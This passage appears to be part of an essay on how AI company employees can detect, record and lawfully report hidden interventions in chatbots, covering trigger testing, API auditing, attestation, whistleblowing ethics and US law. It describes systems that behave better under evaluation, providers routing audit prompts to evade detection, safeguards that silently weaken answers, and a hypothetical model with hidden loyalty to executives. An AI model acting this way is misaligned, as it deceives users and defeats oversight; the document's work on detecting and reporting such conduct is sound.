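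A precise tip changes this completely. Say an insider reports that the chatbot softens its criticism whenever a request names a particular water company. A tester can write pairs of requests that are identical except for the name, and compare the success rates in the two groups, or arms. Here "success" might mean that the answer identifies a known flaw in the accident report. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average, a standard formula gives the number of trials for each arm:

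n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a fall from 80 to 60 per cent, n is about 82, or 164 requests in total. The table applies the same formula to less convenient cases.

| What the tester knows | Requests needed |
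|---|---|
| Nothing; 0.03 per cent of requests are affected | About 10,000 for a 95 per cent chance of touching one |
| Nothing, and the tester looks for a fall in the average score | About 700 million in each arm |
| The exact trigger | 82 in each arm, 164 in total |
| The trigger, but it fires only half the time, so success falls to 70 per cent | 294 in each arm, 588 in total |
| A list of 20 possible triggers, one of them right | About 6,200 in total, with a stricter threshold for each to limit false alarms |

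The tester should fix the scoring rule in advance, keep the graders from knowing which set of requests an answer came from, and send both sets over the same period. The requests should cover many tasks, since repeating one question 82 times mostly measures how the model responds to that question. A clear result would show that the company's name alters the answers, but not why, because biased training data could have the same effect.

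Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, proposes a similar procedure for finding systems that behave better under evaluation than in normal use. The tester varies one possible trigger at a time and checks whether behaviour differs mainly in response to that trigger. Ferrara lists five kinds of trigger: the wording of the prompt, technical information such as the route it arrives by, who the user seems to be, the overall pattern of requests, and signs of monitoring. An openly declared safety filter is not a defeat device under Ferrara's definition, because its operator has not concealed the trigger. The definition does not require intent, so a system can meet it even if nobody designed the behaviour.

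An insider can describe a trigger in one sentence, without sharing any code. But if the trigger is one person's user account, the tester also needs that person's cooperation, and once the company has switched the intervention off, only internal records can confirm that it existed.

### What research on auditing APIs can detect

Researchers have mostly studied a simpler kind of deception, in which a company sells access to one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect this. Programs they trained to tell a model's text from its quantised copy's were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of sets of answers could detect some full substitutions, but when the quantised copy supplied only a fifth of the answers, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. A dishonest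 provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

Some providers return log probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word or word fragment was under the model. These reveal much more than the text does. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared the log probabilities over time. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. When they asked providers about some of the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. The method can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it is worse at detecting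 changes made with small LoRA adapters, and it cannot tell whether a change came from a new model or new hardware.

The group's 2026 method needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model will tip the balance between them. Sampling five such prompts three times each is usually enough for a check, and monitoring an endpoint hourly would cost about half a dollar a year. Over 23 days, the researchers used this method to find the eight changes described earlier.

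*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses partial substitution. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely that copy would be to produce each returned answer. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for a shared shift before counting the answers that remain abnormal. It wrongly flagged no more than 6.9 per cent of audits at any of 26 honest endpoints. With 200 requests, it detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In one of the other three, it detected nothing even with 400 requests.

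None of these methods would reliably expose a hidden conditional intervention. The lowest rate that *API-TAIL* tested was 5 per cent, more than 160 times Anthropic's estimate for Fable 5. Its method also requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for Claude or the models behind ChatGPT. Monitoring with a fixed prompt can miss an intervention because the prompt may not trigger it. For example, the letter "x" will never set off a classifier that looks for questions about a water company.

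### Test scores that nobody can interpret

Professional evaluators had a related problem in June 2026, even with safeguards that Anthropic had made visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded these switches in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested.

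The scores depended heavily on how testers counted refused questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as failures. The first score ranked it second and the other 94th, but neither measures Fable 5 alone. The article adds that testing without the classifiers would measure a product the public can't use, while a score that includes them could go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusted a threshold.

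A hidden limit would be worse because it would leave no refusals to count and no log to search. Evaluators would record the weakened answers as the model's real ability, which could mislead customers and lead safety assessors to underestimate what the unrestricted model can do.

Access before release helps with part of this. The research organisation METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 through an API before release, although DeepLearning.AI's article says the model could not be independently evaluated because it was not public. The test covered 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but METR called it preliminary and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic later published a useful comparison itself. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that Anthropic put Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in one table when it launched them in September. A footnote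 attributed a 5.1-point gap on a programming benchmark to the cybersecurity safeguards, since the weights were identical.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation would let outsiders check which software is running instead of inferring it from the model's answers. The company runs its program in an enclave, a part of the processor that even the machine's administrators can't read or alter. The hardware calculates a hash of the program, a short code that changes if any part of the program does. It then signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026). A user can compare this hash with the one for an approved version. Chan suggests using such signatures to prove that the system prompt in use matches the published one.

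The slowdown from this protection seems tolerable for ordinary models. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one graphics chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version processed about 3 per cent less text per second, and the wait for the first word grew by 16 per cent. Mathematical proofs of correct computation would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they can be slow. *Trust, but verify* (2025) cites a time of 13 minutes to prove a single answer from a fairly small model.

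*Trust, but verify* also objects that a company could run the approved model in an enclave and answer customers with a different one. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes a way to prevent this by including the enclave's encryption key and a fresh random number in the signed statement. The user then knows that the approved program is at the other end of their own connection. A deeper problem is that attestation proves which program is running but not that it is harmless. If the approved version contains a rule about the water company, the signature will still be valid. Somebody independent has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the approved hash.

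To cover hidden interventions, the hash would have to include the prompt handling, the classifiers and the router as well as the model. Weaker schemes leave these out. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed records of API requests and answers, states that such records do not prove the absence of hidden prompts or policy systems. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the strength of the evidence also depends on the quality of the enclave, an up-to-date list of approved versions and trust in the manufacturer. Attestation also needs the company's cooperation, so an employee can't count on it for a change that has already happened.

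### Keeping lawful records

For now, proof will usually depend on records inside the company. The employee needs to make those records easy to find later, which rarely requires taking them.

A short note written the same day is better evidence than a detailed recollection six months later. It should give the date and time, what the employee saw, how their normal work led them to it, who else was present and what anyone said about it. It should separate observations, such as "The server loads this adapter when a request names the water company", from guesses, such as "Management is protecting the water company", because a wrong guess can discredit an accurate observation. The note should also include any innocent explanation the employee considered and why it did or didn't fit.

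The employee can record an internal document's title, location, date and version number, or the reference for a ticket or code change, instead of copying the material itself. An investigator, regulator or court with the right powers can then ask the company for that specific item. A lawyer may also be able to demand that the company preserve it.

The employee should get legal advice before copying anything, sending notes to a personal account or telling anyone outside the company. Even a private note may contain confidential information, and the rules on where to keep it depend on the contract and the country. The rules on secretly recording conversations also vary, and it is a crime in some places. The company's lawyers act for the company, so the employee needs an independent one. It is safer to contact that lawyer from a personal device, because an employer may be able to read work messages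 and conversations with its own chatbot. United States law gives some immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or an official to report a suspected violation, but the employee should still gather only what the report needs.

Bulk copying is a serious mistake because it gives the employer a separate and possibly valid reason to dismiss or sue the employee, and it shifts attention from the hidden change to the copied files. Nobody should take model weights, source code or user data. Stolen weights could give an attacker the whole model without its safeguards, code could reveal how to get around a legitimate filter, and users never agreed to have their conversations used as evidence. The employee also shouldn't use a colleague's access, run unauthorised tests on the live system, or delete or alter anything, including messages that make them look bad.

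Anyone can save dated copies of public documents, including the spec, the system card, the launch post and the help pages. They should do so early because companies revise these documents, as Anthropic did with the Fable 5 card, and a link alone would not show what customers could read on launch day.

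## Deciding whether the change should be reported

An employee who knows roughly what changed, and has lawfully kept a note of it, must still decide whether the change is wrong enough to report. Forethought's argument for reporting hidden interventions depends on a pledge that AI companies have not clearly made. Without that pledge, the employee needs more general reasons to report. Philosophers have developed such reasons mostly for cases involving unsafe products and government secrets. They disagree about whether a duty to report comes from the harm a person could prevent or from the person's own part in the wrong.

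### Preventing harm

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed what became the standard account, which Lee quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. Engineers and other workers may go public about a product's safety if the product will do serious and considerable harm, they have told their superiors, and they have then exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board of directors. Going public becomes a duty only if they also have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

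Suppose the adapter in the water company example does soften criticism of the accident report. The harm could be serious if the accident contaminated drinking water, but probably isn't if it flooded a car park. In that case, De George's rule would not support going to the press, even if the deception annoyed the engineer.

*Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic, 2023) sets out a stricter version of the rule, in which employees need convincing documents before they are even permitted to go public, not only before they have a duty to. Staff at an AI company often see only one piece of a change each, so under this version many of them could never go public, even if they were right. The requirement to exhaust internal channels also works poorly when a company can introduce and withdraw a change within days. In a softer version from teaching material at TU Delft, a Dutch technical university, workers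 need only use as many internal procedures as is reasonable given the danger to others and their own safety.

De George's conditions are the same for the engineer who trained the adapter and for a colleague who happened to see it load. The engineer will usually have better documentary evidence and so is more likely to have a duty to report, while the colleague may only have good reason to ask a question. The conditions do not count the engineer's part in the deception as a separate factor.

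### Avoiding complicity

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis (1996) argued that De George's standard theory has too many exceptions among real whistleblowers to hold as a general rule. He tested it on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The crew were already dead, so his testimony could not save them. It could help keep the official record accurate, but a false record is not the sort of harm De George had in mind. Many hidden changes to a chatbot are similar, because users get a misleading account of something and nobody is injured.

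Davis instead derives the duty to blow the whistle "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", as quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, he thinks an employee must blow the whistle if she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows.

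This rule is demanding for the builder of the adapter, whose work has already contributed and does so again each time the server loads the file. Someone who only noticed the change may have contributed nothing, in which case Davis's theory creates no duty. But people can contribute without touching the code. An evaluator who learns that the model doesn't treat all companies alike, but writes in the system card that it does, has helped to hide the change. So has a release reviewer who says nothing, because speaking up is part of the reviewer's job.

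*On complicity theory* (Kline, 2006) defends the older account. Kline thinks Davis misunderstood it and misread standard examples such as Challenger and the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. His main objection is that complicity can't explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers even though a report can damage a company's reputation, lose its shareholders money and put its employees out of work. If the purpose were only to keep the employee from being complicit, the public would have little reason to accept that harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Davis's account covers only current insiders, which many people find counterintuitive. An engineer who built the adapter, resigned and spoke out six months later would not count as a whistleblower, even if the adapter were still running.

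Kline's objection is convincing for the witness, whose information can protect users even if the witness did nothing wrong. Davis is more convincing about the builder, since most people would expect more of someone who made the change than of someone who only saw it. The two accounts can be combined so that the harm and the deception determine how far a report may go, and the employee's part in them determines how strong that employee's duty to report is. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* makes a related point about public officials, whose responsibility varies with their power to resist an unjust practice. By that reasoning, a junior engineer who loaded the adapter on instruction has a weaker duty to report than the director who approved it.

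Under professional codes, bystanders have less excuse for staying silent. The Conversation's *Where were the whistleblowers in the Volkswagen emissions scandal* quotes a code under which software engineers should disclose actual or potential dangers they reasonably believe to be associated with software, and should put the public interest above duties to their employer. This duty is not limited to engineers who wrote the software. *Whistle-blowing and morality* quotes an engineering ethics textbook that goes further than De George and holds that the conditions that make whistleblowing permissible also make it obligatory.

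A duty to report whenever reporting is justified would ask a great deal of employees. According to Novakovic, Jeff Morris spent five years trying to get the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the financial regulator to act on harmful advice that the bank's planners were giving elderly customers, before he went to the media in 2013. His disclosures helped bring about a royal commission, but the bank dismissed him, his family left under the financial strain, and doctors diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder. Given such cases, De George seems right to be reluctant to turn every justified report into a duty. An employee can have good grounds for reporting and still not be blameworthy for deciding that the personal consequences would be too severe, unless the employee is helping the harm continue.

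### A test for hidden changes

De George's conditions apply to going public, which needs far more justification than asking a colleague. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, distinguishes reports made inside an organisation, to a supervisory authority and to the public through the media, and considers the last the most ethically difficult. Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, describe two families of theory that roughly match public and internal reporting. One treats whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of individual conscience, and the other as an ordinary duty that helps an organisation correct itself. They think the two are useful together.

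An employee who finds a hidden change has four main options. They can do nothing, or they can raise it internally, for example by asking the feature's owner where users learn about the change. They can also make a formal report, which is a written concern sent to someone whose job is to investigate, or report the change to an outside body with power over the company.

| Consideration | Strengthens the case for reporting | Weakens it |
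|---|---|---|
| Severity | Danger to life, liberty, health or a fair election; false results that others will build on | A change of style, or a slightly less useful answer |
| People affected | A large number, or a few selected for who they are; children, patients, people in crisis, dissidents | A small random sample; professionals who can easily check the answer |
| Published promise | A specific, current sentence says the opposite | The change conflicts only with a broad aim, or with nothing |
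| Intent to conceal | Public denials; orders to keep it out of the records; answers built to look normal | Secrecy only about triggers and thresholds; an announcement that people overlooked |
| Reversibility | The effects outlast the change, or the change passes into later models | The company can switch it off and users can redo the work |
| Who already knows | Nobody able to stop it knows, or the people able to stop it ordered it | A responsible person has the full facts and is acting on them |

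Adding up the rows would be a mistake. Serious danger can justify an outside report even if the company never promised anything. Otherwise, a company could unfairly protect itself by publishing no spec. A broken promise about something trivial rarely justifies more than a question. Even a small percentage can matter, since an intervention on 0.03 per cent of requests alters 30,000 answers a day if the service handles 100 million. A change aimed at one journalist may be worse than a clumsy filter that affects thousands of people.

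The decision depends partly on whether anyone in authority knows about the change. If an engineer enabled the adapter without telling anyone, the safeguards lead will probably be glad to hear about it, and asking a question may resolve the matter within hours. If the chief executive ordered it, the same question might only prompt the company to tidy its records.

How sure the employee needs to be depends on what is at stake and who receives the report. Let q be the probability that the suspicion is correct, s the probability that a report would then stop the harm, H the size of the harm, and C the damage from a mistaken report. Leaving aside the cost to the employee, a report does more good than damage on average if

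q × s × H > (1 − q) × C, or equivalently q > C ÷ (C + sH).

If the harm would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and a report has an even chance of stopping it, a probability of about 9 per cent that the concern is correct is enough to justify reporting. If a mistaken public accusation would do as much damage as the harm itself, the figure rises to 67 per cent. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real case, and the law sets its own thresholds. The formula is still useful because it shows why a confidential question needs much less evidence than a newspaper interview. It also shows why De George's demand for convincing documents is too strict for a confidential question but about right for an interview.

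### The case for secrecy

An employee who reports a confidential safeguard may be breaking a promise that protects people. Novakovic notes that companies have valid reasons for keeping their practices private, and that even a justified breach can leave an obligation to make amends. An engineer would still have to honour a confidentiality clause, and publishing a filter's weak points could still do harm, even if some philosophers are right that employees owe their firms no loyalty because employment is only an exchange of labour for money.

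The practical argument for hiding a safeguard, which Anthropic gave for Fable 5, is that attackers can probe a visible filter, so it has to be broader. Honest users then lose legitimate help. A student might be refused help with ordinary chemistry because the company had to block everything near a dangerous topic, whereas a hidden filter could have allowed those questions.

This is a good argument for keeping secret how a filter works, and sometimes for not notifying a user each time it acts, but a much weaker one for hiding that the filter exists. A sentence in the launch post such as "We limit help with designing biological weapons" gives an attacker almost nothing to test against. Naming exactly what a filter blocks would sometimes be dangerous, for example if it blocks one unpublished route to a pathogen, but the company could still name the broader subject.

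Disclosing that a silent safeguard exists can itself cause harm. Far more people distrusted Fable 5's answers than ever received a weakened one, and they would have been spared the worry if Anthropic had said nothing, at least until somebody found out. But the people who did receive weakened answers would have gone on relying on them. If a company can't admit to silently weakening answers without making its users doubt all of them, it has a strong reason to refuse openly or switch models openly instead.

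Developers also influence answers through training in ways that users can't see, for example by making models avoid violent or sexual material. One reason to treat later changes differently is that training usually affects everyone, including independent testers, whereas testers may not encounter a conditional change. Where training has a similarly selective effect, the employee should judge it by the same six considerations.

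Much of a spec consists of broad aims, and a model will miss some of them. If employees treat every departure as a scandal, a sensible company will publish vaguer promises, or none, and outsiders will know less than before. This is a serious reason to ignore small shortfalls, but it does not excuse software that someone built to do the opposite of what the spec describes. Some statements in a spec are also precise, such as the constitution's rule against passing off watered-down work.

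Frequent reporting can also make a workplace worse. Engineers who expect a colleague to report an awkward comment may stop writing down their doubts, which an investigator would later need. Innocent colleagues may also lose their jobs because of a disclosure. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* argues that whistleblowing should remain a last resort rather than become a common way of holding people to account. This is sensible advice for outside reports, but it would backfire for internal questions, because an employee who can't casually ask whether a feature is public can only stay silent or escalate.

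An employee who reports a change should normally say that it was made and what effect it has, and leave out thresholds, trigger lists and code unless the recipient needs them and can protect them. Delmas (2015) defends a similar limit for state secrets in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*. She regards disclosing them without authorisation as a form of political vigilantism that may be justified if it is suitably constrained and exposes something the public ought to know and deliberate about.

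### Five cases

Fable 5 as first shipped was a borderline case. The weakened answers could waste months of a research group's work, and some of the affected groups might have been studying safety. But few organisations were likely to encounter the safeguard, they could use other models, and Anthropic could switch it off quickly. The method conflicted with a fairly specific sentence in the constitution, and the answers were meant to look normal. Before launch, anyone who built or tested the safeguard had good grounds for a formal report asking the company to make it visible or, failing that, to announce it in the launch post. The builders had a stronger duty to report than the testers, because they were making the thing that would mislead people.

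An outside report would have been harder to justify once the system card was public, because whistleblowing normally involves non-public information and anyone could now read the relevant paragraph. An employee who knew that the published estimate of 0.03 per cent was badly wrong, or that the safeguard regularly caught medical research, would have had something new to report. No evidence suggests that either was true. Reasonable people would still disagree about whether the change was acceptable and properly disclosed. Someone who fears that rivals will build dangerous systems without safeguards may think a little deception is justified if it slows them down. Others may think that the system card barely counted as disclosure, and that customers who paid for the best model had a right to a plain warning.

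Suppose a company makes its chatbot's political answers more favourable to a government, but only for users in one region. This could affect a great many people, and the most vulnerable, such as dissidents and members of minorities, might make dangerous decisions based on the answers. If the change runs during an election, switching it off afterwards won't undo the result. An employee who finds it should make a formal report immediately. An outside report is justified if the company confirms the change and refuses to stop it or tell users, and sooner if the election is near or senior managers are protecting the change.

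The employee should first rule out a less sinister explanation. Local law may forbid certain statements, and a chatbot that openly declines to make them is censored but not deceptive. The company might also argue that a restricted service is better for people in the region than none. People can reasonably disagree about that, but the argument justifies only a service that is open about its restrictions, not one that presents praise for the government as a neutral answer. The decision is much harder if the law also forbids the company to tell users about the restrictions. Employees who live in the region may face prison for speaking out, and nobody should expect them to do so as readily as a colleague abroad.

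A hidden loyalty to the company's executives would be the most serious of the five. Such a model might work normally on other requests but quietly give bad advice to anyone whose request threatens the chief executive's position. It could mislead directors, journalists, regulators and eventually governments that depend on it. No ordinary product need explains such a loyalty, and it could spread to the model's successors if developers use the model to help train them. De George's instruction to exhaust internal channels fails here because the executives who control those channels benefit from the change. The employee could go to independent directors, if there are any, but need not wait for them before reporting outside the company.

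People disagree mostly about how much evidence an employee needs before reporting. Models can flatter their makers because of their training data, and xAI said that the February 2025 instruction telling Grok to ignore certain criticism of Elon Musk was one employee's unapproved edit. A prompt that forbids jokes about the chief executive warrants an internal question, while a training file that rewards the model for deceiving the board warrants an outside report. In cases between these, some people would want to understand the mechanism before accusing anybody, and others would take a confidential but incomplete account to a regulator. The second group has the better argument because the harm could be severe and a confidential inquiry is a small burden, provided they make clear that they are reporting a suspicion.

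Employees usually don't need to report an unannounced test of a model's tone. Companies routinely give a random sample of users a slightly warmer or brisker version for a week, and announcing the test could change how people respond to it. The effect is small, temporary and unrelated to anyone's identity, and a vague promise of transparency about "significant" changes probably doesn't cover such a test.

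A test of a model's tone is more likely to need reporting if the sample includes people in distress, or if the company is measuring how long a warm tone keeps lonely users talking. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update showed that tone can affect more than style. An employee who sees a tone test should ask whether it excludes children and people in crisis, and make a formal report if nobody can answer. Some people object to any experiment on users who haven't agreed to it. They have a case for changing company policy, but an ordinary tone test is a weak basis for accusing an employer of wrongdoing.

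A company can legitimately keep the triggers and thresholds of its filter against weapons requests secret, because it tells the public that it blocks such requests and users see a refusal. An employee who thinks the filter blocks too many innocent chemistry questions should raise this with the team that runs it. Publishing the thresholds would help the people the filter is meant to stop, and neither De George nor Davis offers support for doing so.

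A filter that replaces correct chemistry with plausible errors without telling the user is more troubling. The errors might stop a would-be poisoner, but they might also injure a legitimate chemist who follows the instructions. This deserves a formal report, although some safety specialists would accept the risk for a very narrow class of weapons. The most urgent case is when the company has quietly switched the filter off, perhaps to save money, while still telling the public that it works. Users would notice only that the chatbot had become more helpful. An employee who discovers this should report it internally the same day, and go to an outside authority if the company doesn't restore the filter at once.

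## Legal protection in the United States

Whistleblower protections in American law mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and a developer breaks no law merely by departing from its own model spec. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has instead passed laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railways and food processing, none of them written for AI. To be protected, an employee who reports a hidden change therefore has to connect it to something a statute covers, usually a violation of law and occasionally a serious danger to the public.

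That connection can depend on how the employee words the report. Suppose the engineer in the water company example tells a manager only that the adapter "goes against our spec". A court may decide that this was not a report of a legal violation. The engineer would be in a much better position if the report also said that the company sells subscriptions by promising candid answers, and that the adapter may turn this promise into false advertising.

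### When a broken promise may be illegal

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. In 2014, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by promising that their messages would disappear, when recipients had several easy ways to keep them. A developer that advertises impartial answers while secretly slanting them would risk a similar charge.

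The developer could reply that its spec expresses an aim, not a fact about the product. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics in 2017. Shareholders had sued after the chief executive broke the code, and the court held that such codes are aspirational. The case was about investors, but the reasoning also fits a sentence such as "we want our model to be fair". It applies much less well to a specific statement about the company's own conduct, such as OpenAI's commitment not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, which is closer to a factual promise.

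Disclosure is another likely defence. The FTC generally does not accept small print as a correction to a misleading headline, so a paragraph in the Fable 5 system card might not have corrected the impression left by a launch post that omitted the safeguard. However, the customers most affected were AI developers, who are more likely than most people to read a system card.

An employee who reports a hidden change usually needs protection from a different law than the one that makes the change illegal. The FTC Act, for example, prohibits deceptive practices but has no provision that protects employees who report them. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a federal criminal statute forbids retaliation against people who give law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. But an ordinary breach of section 5 of the FTC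 Act is not a crime, so that statute would rarely help.

### California's general whistleblower law

The second law for most staff at the leading AI companies is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. LawAI considers it their most important existing protection, because most of these companies are headquartered in California. It applies to employees in any industry who have "reasonable cause to believe" that they are disclosing a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. An employee who is wrong about the violation is still protected if the belief was reasonable.

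Section 5 of the FTC Act is a federal statute, and California has its own laws against false advertising and unfair business practices. An engineer who reasonably suspects that a hidden adapter breaks any of these laws can report it under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. The report should name the public statement, describe the effect of the change and, ideally, identify the law. It doesn't have to be a legal brief, but an hour with a lawyer may help the engineer turn a complaint about company values into a report the statute covers.

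The law, reproduced by FindLaw, protects employees who report to a public authority such as a regulator or the police, to one of their own managers, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knew about the violation. This matters for hidden changes because the manager an engineer tells may be the one who approved the adapter.

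An employee can also refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law. But the clause on refusals lacks the words "reasonable cause to believe", so a refusal may have no protection if a court later finds that the adapter was legal. Refusing to load the adapter may therefore be riskier than loading it and reporting it.

Proving retaliation is often the hardest part of a whistleblower's case. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not for her objections, and outsiders can't tell who is right. California law makes retaliation easier to prove by requiring the employee to show only that the report contributed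 to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the report. A successful employee can recover legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, in addition to other remedies.

### What SB 53 adds for safety staff

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code does not protect someone who reports conduct that is dangerous but legal. California partly filled this gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

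The whistleblower chapter of California's SB 53 protects only a "covered employee". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, this means an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who maintains a classifier for bioweapons requests should qualify. A product manager who writes system prompts or an infrastructure engineer who notices a strange routing rule probably doesn't, even though people in these roles are the most likely to come across many hidden changes.

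A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, but only if it results from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must be doing one of three things:

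- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under the single-incident rule, a hidden change that made medical advice slightly worse for millions of people could cause hundreds of deaths through separate conversations and still fall below the threshold. The list of causes also excludes some risks, such as LawAI's example of a model that offers extremely effective help with conventional explosives. LawAI was analysing an early draft with a threshold of 100 people, but the enacted law still leaves conventional explosives off the list.

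Covered employees can also report violations of the Act's transparency rules, even when no one is in danger. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer must also follow its own safety framework and may not make such statements about its compliance with it. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The state Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer.

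SB 53 works best for hidden changes such as a company switching off its filter against weapons requests while its framework still describes the filter as active. A covered employee could report the danger, the false statement and the failure to follow the framework.

The Act also requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The report must describe any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on the model's use. This could cover some undisclosed safeguards, but a company could reasonably argue that a restriction on only certain users is not generally applicable, or that a new filter or steering vector does not make the model substantially modified. The law leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough.

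An employee outside the covered group still has some protection, because SB 53 preserves section 1102.5. The infrastructure engineer could therefore report a breach of the transparency rules under that older statute. But the engineer lacks SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule, and has no legal right to use the Act's anonymous internal channel.

Large developers must provide that channel to covered employees who believe in good faith that they have information about either kind of problem. The company must send the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any who are accused in the report. Covered employees can also report to the state Attorney General, including through a hotline, or to a federal authority. California exempts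 their reports from public-records requests.

Most of the hidden changes discussed so far would not qualify. A model that softened its criticism of a water company might leave residents in danger, but it would not be doing any of the three things on the list. The original Fable 5 safeguard weakened research answers, so its harm was commercial and scientific, and Anthropic had described the safeguard in the system card. A hidden loyalty to a chief executive might help the model evade its developer's control, but an employee would also have to connect it to mass casualties or enormous property damage. A fall in the company's share price would not count, since the Act excludes lost equity value.

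SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal government body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The law may therefore be least useful when a government asks for the hidden change, one of the situations that most worried Forethought.

### Investors and the effect of a stock listing

An employee can also argue that a hidden change deceived the company's investors. Two federal statutes protect such reports, but they treat internal reports very differently.

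The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities, wire, bank or mail fraud, other fraud against shareholders, or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. The protection covers reports to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The act applies to companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file regular public reports with it, and to subsidiaries whose results those companies consolidate in their accounts.

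Of the kinds of misconduct covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, wire fraud is the most likely to fit a hidden change, because it can involve taking customers' money under false pretences online. If a company sells a chatbot as impartial while managers secretly slant it, an employee might reasonably suspect wire fraud. The employee needs some evidence of intent, since an honest error is not fraud. Some courts have also interpreted the Act as mainly concerned with shareholders, so a complaint about deceived customers is less certain to qualify for protection.

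The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay and a longer period in which to sue, but the employee must report to the SEC first. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, reported suspected securities violations to senior management and lost his job soon afterwards. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him from retaliation because he had not told the SEC. The SEC has since specified that employees must report to it in writing before the retaliation occurs.

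An employee of an AI company who reports a hidden change only to a manager may have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley but not under Dodd-Frank, which protects employees only once they have reported to the SEC in writing. Many companies would rather hear about such a change first, but this requirement gives employees a reason to go to the SEC before telling their employer.

According to Wilson and colleagues, the OpenAI employees' complaint of 2024, described below, treated a failure to keep public safety commitments as a knowing misrepresentation to investors. They point out that under this approach, employees of a company with no safety commitments would have nothing to report. The same problem applies to model specs, because employees have more legal protection when their company makes precise promises than when it publishes vague aspirations or nothing.

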